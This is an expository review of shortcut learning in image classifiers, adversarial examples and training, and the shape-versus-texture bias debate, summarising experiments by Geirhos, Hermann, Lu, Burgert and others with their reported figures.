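# Shortcut learning in image classifiers, and whether adversarial training makes their features more human-like

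## Image classifiers, shortcuts and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, such as "cat" or "school bus". For more than a decade the leading classifiers have been deep neural networks, which learn their decision rules from labelled examples. Several different rules usually fit the same examples, and networks that score very well on standard tests often get part of their score from surface texture, backgrounds or patterns too faint for people to see. Adversarial training trains networks to withstand small changes to a picture that are designed to mislead them. Because people barely notice such changes, a network that withstands them may rely more on the features people use. But "human-like" can mean several things, and a network may be human-like in only some of these senses.

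### From pixels to a category

A digital picture is a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. A feature is any property of the image that the network computes in this way and uses to classify it. The last layer produces one score per category. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 67%, 24% and 9%.

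Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. For each batch of images, the training procedure computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, regardless of which features produced it.

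Two collections of labelled pictures recur in this research. CIFAR-10 is the small one: 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories. ImageNet supplied the material for an annual contest that began in 2010, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Its classification task has 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet won, with the correct label missing from its five best guesses for 16.4% of the test images, against 25.8% for the previous year's winner. The best networks have since brought that error below 1%, according to Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*

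AlexNet and the ResNets, a family that many of the experiments use, are convolutional networks. They slide small grids of weights across the image to detect the same local patterns everywhere, and their later layers combine these patterns over larger areas. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, as a language model processes words. Any patch can exchange information with any other from the first layer on.

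### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy problem to sort the rules that a network might learn. The network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Some rules fail even on the training pictures, e.g. "star if there is a white pixel", since both shapes contain white pixels. Others rely on accidental details of the training pictures and fail on new pictures from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. At least three rules work on both sets of pictures: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. People intend the network to use shape, but the one that Geirhos and colleagues trained had learned position, and its accuracy dropped to chance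 once position no longer predicted the answer.

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change, because it is not the intended rule. A high score on test data from the same source as the training data cannot show whether a network uses a shortcut. Finding out requires changing the images so that the candidate rules lead to different answers, then checking which rule the network's answers match.

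A feature is spurious if it correlates with the label in the training data without determining it, and core if it does determine the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, but a landbird in front of a lake is still a landbird, so the background is spurious and the bird's own characteristics are core. Which features are core depends on the task, and for someone sorting the same photographs by habitat, the background would be the core feature.

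The best-known real case involves cows. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for cows on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and not cow. A handful of photographs is weak evidence, but the same researchers also ran a controlled test with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. Their network misclassified 19.06% of the animals at the places where it had trained and 41.04% at new places in the same region. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal lowered these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new places was still more than twice as high. The wider scenery is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and other conditions, such as lighting,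 also differ from place to place.

The medical case is better documented. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia ranks above a random one without (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which were not used in training. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by institution alone achieves an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. A separate network identified the institution for over 99.9% of the X-rays from either source. It could use a metal token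 that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other regions were also enough to identify the institution.

A network can identify the hospital, but the pneumonia network may not have done so. To test this, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two institutions. When both institutions had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored about the same on the training institutions (0.739) as on Indiana (0.732). When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the score on the training institutions rose to 0.899, while the Indiana score was 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are rough, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

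Newer and larger models may also have this problem. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined a model trained on X-rays and medical reports together. They focused on collapsed lungs, because patients with this condition often already have a chest drain when they are X-rayed, and a model can use the drain to identify the condition. They attached simple classifiers to the model's layers and found that, for images with drains, the classifiers were more confident at later layers, which is consistent with a shortcut. The evidence is fairly weak because the AUC differed little between images with drains (0.840) and without (0.812), and the labels had missed a drain in three of the five images they inspected by eye.

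### Adversarial examples

People can see drains and pastures, but a network can also change its answer when a person sees no difference in the image. Let x be an image that a network classifies correctly, and let δ be a perturbation, made up of one small number for each pixel value. If the network misclassifies x + δ and the size of δ is at most the perturbation budget ε, then x + δ is an adversarial example. Wichmann and Geirhos show a photograph of bananas that a standard ResNet classifies as a crocodile after no pixel value has changed by more than 1% of the full range.

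The size of a change to an image is commonly measured with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, i.e. ordinary distance. Budgets in the two norms are not comparable number for number, because they permit different kinds of change. For example, a change of 0.01 to every value of a 224-by-224 colour image (on a scale from 0 to 1) has an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 and an ℓ2 size of 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. An ℓ2 budget of 3.9 would also allow 15 values to change from one end of the scale to the other if the rest of the image stayed the same.

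Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a 1% change to each pixel can overturn the answer of even a very simple classifier. For example, a classifier might take a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, multiply each of the 10,000 values by a weight and add up the results. A positive sum means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". If every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and a photograph scores +2, the probability of "cat" is 88%. Darkening every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightening every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 per pixel. Over 10,000 pixels, the score falls by 5, to −3, and the probability of "cat" falls to about 5%.

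In general the shift is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of pixels. The shift in the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same strength would do almost no harm, because its effects mostly cancel. In the example it would typically move the score by about 0.05. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the aligned change on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With an ε of 0.25, which leaves the digits easy to read, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

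Researchers dispute whether the same arithmetic explains the failures of deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that deep networks behave almost linearly around a given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found the opposite, that networks are more non-linear in adversarial directions than in random ones. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews another theory, which attributes adversarial examples to features that predict the label but that a small perturbation can disrupt.

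### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the loss on pictures as they come. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst version of each picture that the budget permits. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its label, L the loss and E the average over the data. The inner maximization attacks the current network by perturbing the image to increase the loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The label y doesn't change, so the network has to learn to classify a perturbed image of a cat as a cat.

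Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so it is usually approximated with projected gradient descent. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, each pixel value could move by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack starts from a random point within that range, computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, and moves every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. The projection then returns any value that has left its permitted range to the edge of that range, so a value that began at 100 and has climbed to 109 returns to 108. (With an ℓ2 limit, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer.) The attack performs the step and projection seven times, recomputing the gradient each time. The training procedure then updates the weights using the perturbed images in place of the originals. Because the network changes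 during training, the attack starts over each time an image is reused.

Goodfellow and colleagues had trained networks against a one-step attack, but Mądry and colleagues found that at larger perturbation budgets such networks learn to resist that attack but still fail against attacks with several steps. A multi-step attack is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation either, but 100,000 random restarts on each of several images ended at very similar losses, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

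A network trained in this way is called robust, and one trained normally is called standard. Robust networks are less accurate on unaltered images. The standard CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly, while their robust network classified 87.3% correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The gap in accuracy on unaltered images has since narrowed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that tests networks against a fixed set of attacks. The best CIFAR-10 network on it at the same budget now classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack, while a standard network gets 94.78% and 0%. These two networks are not quite comparable, because the robust one is much larger and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images.

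The min-max formula depends on human perception only through the labels and the perturbation budget, which is chosen to be too small to change what people see. It contains no term for shape, texture or background. Any further resemblance between robust networks and human vision would be a side effect, and only experiments can show whether it exists.

### Four meanings of "human-like"

Wichmann and Geirhos argue that networks can resemble people along many dimensions and that no single ranking captures this resemblance. Researchers studying robust networks use at least four notions of it.

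A network may prefer the same cue as people, where a cue is a property of the depicted object, such as its outline. When a picture shows the outline of a cat filled with the skin of an elephant, people answer "cat", but standard networks lean toward "elephant". This kind of test shows which of two cues chosen by the experimenter has more influence on the answer, but it does not measure the influence of any other cue.

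A classifier may make the same errors as people. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this, since two observers who are each right on 90% of the images will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them by chance. The more useful measure is how far their image-by-image agreement exceeds that level.

Adversarial training may teach a network to ignore changes that people overlook, such as the one that makes a network label bananas a crocodile, but only up to the size limit used in training. A human-like network should also distinguish pictures that people see as entirely different things, and adversarial training does not directly require this.

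Finally, a network may draw the same category boundaries as people. If someone gradually alters a picture of a dog until it becomes something else, people will stop answering "dog" at some point, and the network's answer may change much earlier, much later or to a different category. Ordinary photographs are a weak test of whether the boundaries match, because they cover a tiny part of all possible images, and two networks can agree on nearly every photograph while classifying the other images quite differently.

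## Shape against texture: the cue-conflict experiment

For much of the 2010s, the usual account was that convolutional networks recognise objects by shape, combining edges into parts such as wheels and parts into whole objects such as cars. Baker, Lu and colleagues tested this in 2018 on AlexNet and VGG-19, another convolutional network. They used black silhouettes, outline drawings, glass figurines, and silhouettes filled with the texture of a different object, all of which keep an object's outline but not its normal surface. According to Wichmann and Geirhos, both networks did poorly on every kind of image, which suggests that they depend on surfaces far more than people do.

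However, the networks had been trained on photographs, so they might fail on a line drawing simply because it looks unlike their training data. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) ran into the same problem in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). Their four networks recognised almost all of 160 ordinary photographs of objects, but did much worse than people on silhouettes of the same objects and worse still on line drawings. The researchers therefore built cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another and look more like photographs than line drawings do.

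### Making the images

Each cue-conflict image combines two photographs by style transfer, a technique that uses a trained network to repaint one picture in the style of another. When a picture passes through the network, every feature detector in a layer responds with some strength at every position. The full pattern of responses records what is where, and style transfer keeps this pattern close to that of the first photograph, say a cat. From the second photograph, say elephant skin, it takes only a summary called the Gram matrix:

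G_ij = Σ_k F_ik × F_jk

Here F_ik is the response of detector i at position k, so G_ij is large when detectors i and j respond strongly at the same positions. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix shows which local patterns occur together but not where. The algorithm adjusts the pixels of a new image step by step until the detector responses to it resemble those for the cat and its Gram matrix resembles the one for the elephant skin.

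Geirhos and colleagues used 16 categories: five animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six other objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). The shapes came from the 160 photographs, ten per category, each showing one object on a white background. The textures came from 48 pictures, three per category. Animal textures were mostly patches of skin or fur. Many manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so their "texture" was often a picture crowded with copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. The researchers kept only source pictures that all four networks classified correctly, because a network's answer to a mixed image would mean little if it could not recognise the originals.

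The cue-conflict set has 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. The analysis leaves out the 80 images whose shape and texture categories match, because they contain no conflict.

### Testing people and networks

Ten people each saw all 1,280 images in a 47-minute session. Each trial began with a small square for 300 milliseconds, followed by the image for 200 milliseconds. (The main text of the paper gives 300 for the image, but the timings in its appendix and the later review by Wichmann and Geirhos both give 200.) A mask of visual noise then covered the image for another 200 milliseconds. The short exposure allows a single glance, and the mask limits further processing in the brain, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in one pass. Finally, a grid of 16 icons appeared for 1.5 seconds, and the person clicked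 one. The instructions did not mention shape or texture, and told people there was no right or wrong answer.

The networks choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many of which are much narrower than the 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues mapped the classes to the categories with WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, so that "tabby cat" counts as "cat". They excluded ImageNet classes that belong to none of the 16 categories. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) regard this step as a distortion in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They give the example of a network whose first choice is "rabbit" and whose second is "cat". Its answer becomes "cat" because "rabbit" is unavailable.

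The score, called shape bias, uses only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of images the network assigns to the shape category, and N_texture is the number it assigns to the texture category. For example, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a ResNet-50 that chose the shape category for 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%. Its shape bias is 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. The other 39.9% of its answers matched neither cue and do not affect the score.

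As a result, shape bias can rise without the network recognising more shapes. Hermann and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary labels with one that had first learned to predict how far an image had been rotated. The second network had a shape bias of 32.3%, against 21.9% for the first. Yet it chose the shape category for 14.2% of the images, hardly more than the first network's 13.5%. Nearly all of the difference in shape bias came from texture answers, which fell from 48.2% to 29.8%.

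### What people and networks answered

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks scored far lower, with 17.2% for VGG-16, 22.1% for ResNet-50, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. Given an image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 put 63.9% of its probability on "Indian elephant", and no kind of cat was among its top three answers. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks, so the shape-bias percentages leave out a substantial fraction of the answers.

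Two more groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. Those told to ignore texture and click on the shape answered almost exactly like the first group, which suggests people use shape by default. Those told to ignore shape still showed a substantial shape bias, so the preference is hard to suppress even on purpose.

Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on their choice of networks or images. Very deep, very wide and very compact networks were all biased toward texture, as was a network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs. The type of image mattered more. When the researchers cut silhouettes out of texture pictures instead of using style transfer, people still preferred shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker. The size of the bias therefore depends partly on how the images are made. *ImageNet-trained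 CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes that the bias exists.

The scores also vary between separately trained copies of the same network. Hermann and colleagues measured 28.2% for their AlexNet and 11.2% for their VGG-16, compared with the 42.9% and 17.2% above. A difference of a few points between two networks therefore means little unless their training was otherwise the same.

### Removing texture from the training data

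One explanation for the preference is that texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge provided the main evidence in 2019 with BagNets, modified ResNet-50s that process an image only in small patches. BagNets cannot use the arrangement of the patches, so they have no access to the outline of a whole object. The largest patches measure 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of a 224-by-224 image. With these patches, a BagNet's top five predictions included the correct label for 86.4% of ImageNet's test images, against 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, the figure was still 70.0%. Wichmann and Geirhos add that BagNets resemble several standard networks in the errors they make and in the parts of an image they respond to. This resemblance matters because the accuracy figures alone show only that a network could manage without global shape, not whether ordinary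 networks use it.

If networks rely on texture because it is enough to classify the images, making it uninformative should change what they learn. Geirhos and colleagues therefore built Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet picture is redrawn in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. Two pictures of dogs may have the brushwork of different paintings, so texture no longer predicts the label, but the outlines mostly survive. They used a different style-transfer method from the one used to make the cue-conflict images, so that the results would not depend on a single technique.

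BagNets did badly on the stylized images even after training on them. The version with 9-pixel patches was right within five guesses on only 10.0% of the test images, and the 33-pixel version on 48.9%. A standard ResNet-50 trained on the same images reached 79.0%, so it must have combined information over larger areas. Its shape bias on the cue-conflict images was 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary ImageNet, so the preference for texture is not a fixed property of convolutional networks. Training on stylized images also carried over to ordinary photographs much better than the reverse. The ResNet-50 trained on stylized images got 82.6% of ordinary photographs right within five guesses, while the one trained on ordinary photographs got only 16.4% of stylized images right.

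The change lowered the network's first-guess accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both collections together brought it back to 74.6%, and a final round on ordinary ImageNet raised it to 76.7%, slightly above the starting point. A system for locating objects in pictures also scored higher on a standard detection test when built on this final network than on the original one (75.1 against 70.7).

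Geirhos and colleagues argued that relying on shape also makes a network more robust, because noise, rain and snow disturb fine texture more than outlines. When they distorted images with noise, reduced contrast and similar changes, the stylized network beat the ordinary one on every type except blur, although it had trained on none of them. But on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 corruptions on which a lower score is better, the stylized network did no better overall (77.3) than the ordinary one (76.7). It handled noise better, but its error rose from 76.8 to 89.3 on JPEG compression and from 79.9 to 90.9 on zoom blur. Training on both stylized and ordinary images clearly helped, lowering the overall score to 69.3 and improving results on 13 of the 15 corruptions. The final round of training on ordinary photographs then undid more than half of that gain, raising the score to 73.8. Since the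 network trained only on stylized images was no more robust overall despite its 81% shape bias, the variety of the training images may matter as much as the use of shape.

### Where the preference comes from

Hermann and colleagues first asked whether convolutional networks find texture easier to learn than shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify images with conflicting shape and texture by one cue or the other. The cleanest test used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter, such as an H made of small S's. The "shape" and "texture" are both letters and differ only in size. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and time to learn the large letter than the small ones.

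Networks that classify mostly by texture also contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of ImageNet-trained networks to predict the shape and texture categories of cue-conflict images. Using the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, they recovered the shape category 77.9% of the time and the texture category 65.6% of the time, where chance is 6.25%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape accuracy fell in the layers after that, so these networks lose some of their shape information before classifying the image.

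The common practice of training on random crops contributes to texture bias. Cropping adds variety to a dataset, but a crop can cover as little as 8% of the picture, and one that small often cuts off the object's outline while leaving its texture intact. When Hermann and colleagues used centre crops instead, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% for ResNet-50 and from 28.2% to 37.5% for AlexNet, although ImageNet accuracy fell by about six points for both.

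Varying the appearance of the training images had a larger effect. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 as Hermann and colleagues added one change after another, without using any stylized images.

| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | Answered by shape | Answered by texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
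| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops covering at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied more often (75% of the time, not 50%) | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The share of images classified by shape more than tripled, so the rise in shape bias here reflects more than a loss of texture answers. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points over the same steps, mostly after the change in cropping.

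The alterations made to training pictures affected shape bias more than the training objective did. SimCLR learns without labels by matching differently altered versions of the same picture, using crops, colour distortion and blur. A ResNet-50 trained with it had a shape bias of 37.0%, against 21.9% for ordinary training with labels, but a network trained on labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%. Architecture also had a small effect. Replacing convolution with attention, the mechanism of vision transformers, left shape bias about the same (20.2% against 23.2%), and three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%.

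Hermann and colleagues concluded that the difference between people and networks may come mainly from the images they see. Their experiments support this for networks but do not show that people acquire their preference for shape in the same way. Wichmann and Geirhos cite a study by Malhotra and colleagues in which people learned new objects whose texture predicted the category better than their shape did. People still relied on shape, while the networks did not. Malhotra and colleagues took this as a sign that human vision starts out inclined toward shape.

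### Shape bias since 2019

In 2021 Geirhos and other colleagues repeated the test on 52 networks. Some newer networks relied more on shape, including adversarially trained ones and CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. According to Wichmann and Geirhos, even these remained substantially more biased toward texture than people are.

Larger training sets have narrowed the gap further, and captions do not seem to be essential. Kim and colleagues tested three OpenCLIP models, trained on about two billion captioned pictures, on the original cue-conflict images and found a statistically clear preference for shape in only one. They found that preference in all three versions of DINOv2 they tested, which were trained on 142 million pictures without captions or labels. In the same experiments, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet still strongly favored texture, with a shape bias of about 23%,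 so the 2018 figure still holds for that network but is no longer typical of the field.

Language can change the result in other ways. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model with fixed weights to help train small classifiers. In one version, the classifier had to treat two pictures as similar when the language model treated the descriptions of their categories as similar. In another, the picture's features passed through part of the language model before reaching the classifier. Both versions answered by shape more often than an ordinary network on cue-conflict images that the researchers made themselves.

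When a model answers questions about pictures in words, its measured shape bias depends on the prompt as well as the model. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that such models seem to lean toward shape by default, but that asking them for the "shape" or "texture" category shifts their answers without much effect on accuracy. Synonyms of the two words also shifted the answers to some degree.

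The highest scores come from changing the order in which a network receives clear and degraded images. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) imitates the development of human vision, which is blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless at birth. It turns measurements of how vision matures between birth and age 25 into a training schedule. Early in training, the network gets pictures with strong blur and little colour. The schedule also breaks each picture into wave patterns, from broad to fine, and deletes those too weak for a person of the simulated age to notice. All three effects fade as the simulated age increases. Testing always uses clear images.

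Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, which contains 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. With ordinary training, the network had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The slowest schedule, which simulates one month of life for each pass through the training data, raised shape bias to 90%, about the level of a four-year-old child. At two months per pass, shape bias was 83% and accuracy was 4.3 points lower than with ordinary training. At four months per pass, shape bias was 70% and accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training, at 65.0%. These shape-bias scores are medians over the 16 shape categories, so they are not exactly comparable with the earlier figures. The increase in shape bias also appeared with two other training sets and eight other architectures, including vision transformers.

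Contrast mattered most, although earlier attempts to imitate infant vision had concentrated on blur. Networks trained with only the contrast part of the schedule had a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone and 85% for all three effects together. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the weak wave patterns, which mostly carry texture, whereas strong ones mostly carry an object's overall structure. The order also mattered, since shuffling the degraded images produced a weaker preference for shape. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has since applied a similar sequence, from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, to networks that learn from video without labels.

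The network on the two-month schedule was also more robust. At high severities of noise, blur and bad weather, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network, and it was three to four times as accurate on images of poor quality, such as heavily compressed ones. Under the strongest projected gradient descent attack that Lu and colleagues tried, its accuracy was 39%, against 11% for the ordinary network. But that attack could change a pixel value by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a thirtieth of the limit that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, so the result is weak evidence that the schedule could replace adversarial training as a defence. The schedule has more of an advantage against ordinary distortions. Under severe impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, the network was about twice as accurate as adversarially trained ones, and its training took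 less than a quarter of the computing time.

Lu and colleagues also tested shape recognition without style transfer. They used IllusionBench, which contains 6,874 pictures of scenes, such as a forest or a market, whose parts are arranged to form the outline of an object. A ResNet-50 trained on the slowest schedule named the hidden object in 36.2% of the pictures, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Three general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 scored 21.2% (Gemini 2.0 Flash), 15.2% (GPT-4o) and 12.5% (Llama 4 Scout), but they were prompted only to choose one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with no mention of a hidden shape, so naming the scene was a reasonable answer. A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred images scored 14.3%, although networks of this type are among the most shape-biased on the cue-conflict test. Learning to ignore a texture taken from another image evidently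 does not teach a network to recognise outlines in other kinds of image.

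## Removing one cue at a time: is the texture bias real?

The cue-conflict test shows whether a network classifies an image by shape or by texture when the two indicate different classes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue that the test is a poor guide to what a network uses on ordinary photographs. They weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy the network lost. By that measure, convolutional networks depend most on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts, and much less on texture.

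### Complaints about the cue-conflict images

One of Burgert and colleagues' three objections to the original experiment is that its texture cues contain more than texture. Style transfer also carries over colours and fragments of outline, so when an image combines a boat's shape with a chair's texture, a network that answers "chair" may have recognised part of a chair. Kim and colleagues found some support for this when they compared how well networks recognised each category in cue-conflict images with how well they recognised it in silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the shape cue tracked accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, and accuracy on the texture cue partly tracked the shape measures too. The shape cue therefore seems to preserve edges better than whole outlines, and the texture cue seems to contain some shape.

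Another complaint is that the texture covers the whole picture, background included, while the shape occupies only part of it. Convolutional networks add up local evidence from every position, so the texture category gets more of it. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues tested 86 networks on images whose texture appears only inside the object. The images came from *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022). Shape bias rose substantially across the networks. For ordinary networks, masking the background raised it about as much as training on stylized images did. The networks had not changed, so a good part of the measured texture bias comes from how much of the picture the texture fills.

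The last complaint is that people answered by clicking icons that show the outline of each category, which may have nudged them toward shape. Burgert and colleagues did not repeat the cue-conflict test with other buttons, so the size of this effect is unknown. In a survey by Kim and colleagues, 22 people tried to name both categories in each cue-conflict image. They got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures, so some of the 95.9% shape bias in people may come from failing to identify the textures. All these problems would widen the measured gap between people and networks.

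### Preferring a cue and relying on it

Burgert and colleagues also distinguish between preferring a cue and relying on it. A network prefers texture if it classifies by texture when texture and shape indicate different categories. It relies on texture if its accuracy falls when texture is removed from ordinary pictures.

A network can prefer one cue without depending on it. Suppose it can recognise a cat from its fur alone or from its outline alone, but responds slightly more strongly to texture. It will call every cat with elephant skin an elephant, which gives it a shape bias of zero. Yet it will still recognise a cat in a normal photograph after the fur is smoothed away, because the outline is still there. A small loss of accuracy when a cue is removed therefore does not show that a network ignores that cue, and it cannot refute a preference measured by putting cues in conflict. In this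 respect, the paper's title claims more than its method can show.

The paper's more careful claim is that convolutional networks have no *inherent* texture bias. Geirhos and colleagues had already shown this by training on stylized images. Burgert and colleagues add evidence from other fields. Compared with networks trained on everyday photographs, their ResNet-50s trained on medical images tended to depend more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

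### The suppression tests

The main experiment used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of the 16 categories from the cue-conflict test. Burgert and colleagues altered each photograph in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the patches, each about 75 pixels wide.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid, whose patches are about 37 pixels wide.
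- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours and gives more weight to those of similar colour. This smooths fur or brickwork but leaves strong edges sharp.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, with the same brief exposure and noise mask as in the cue-conflict test. They then chose from an alphabetical grid of category names, without icons, or clicked a button marked "not clear". For the networks, the researchers added up the probabilities of all ImageNet classes in each category and counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total was above 0.5.

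The table gives relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals. People recognised 96.9% of the originals and the standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4%.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
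| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| DeiT (vision transformer) | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling small patches reduced accuracy the most for both people and networks, but people lost only 24% of their accuracy, while the standard ResNet-50 lost 72%. The modern ResNet-50, which differs only in being trained for longer and on more heavily altered pictures, lost 38%, so the standard version's weakness comes largely from its training.

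CLIP came closest to people overall. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions made it more human-like, but DeiT, which was trained on ImageNet without captions, kept nearly as much accuracy as CLIP under the 6-by-6 shuffle.

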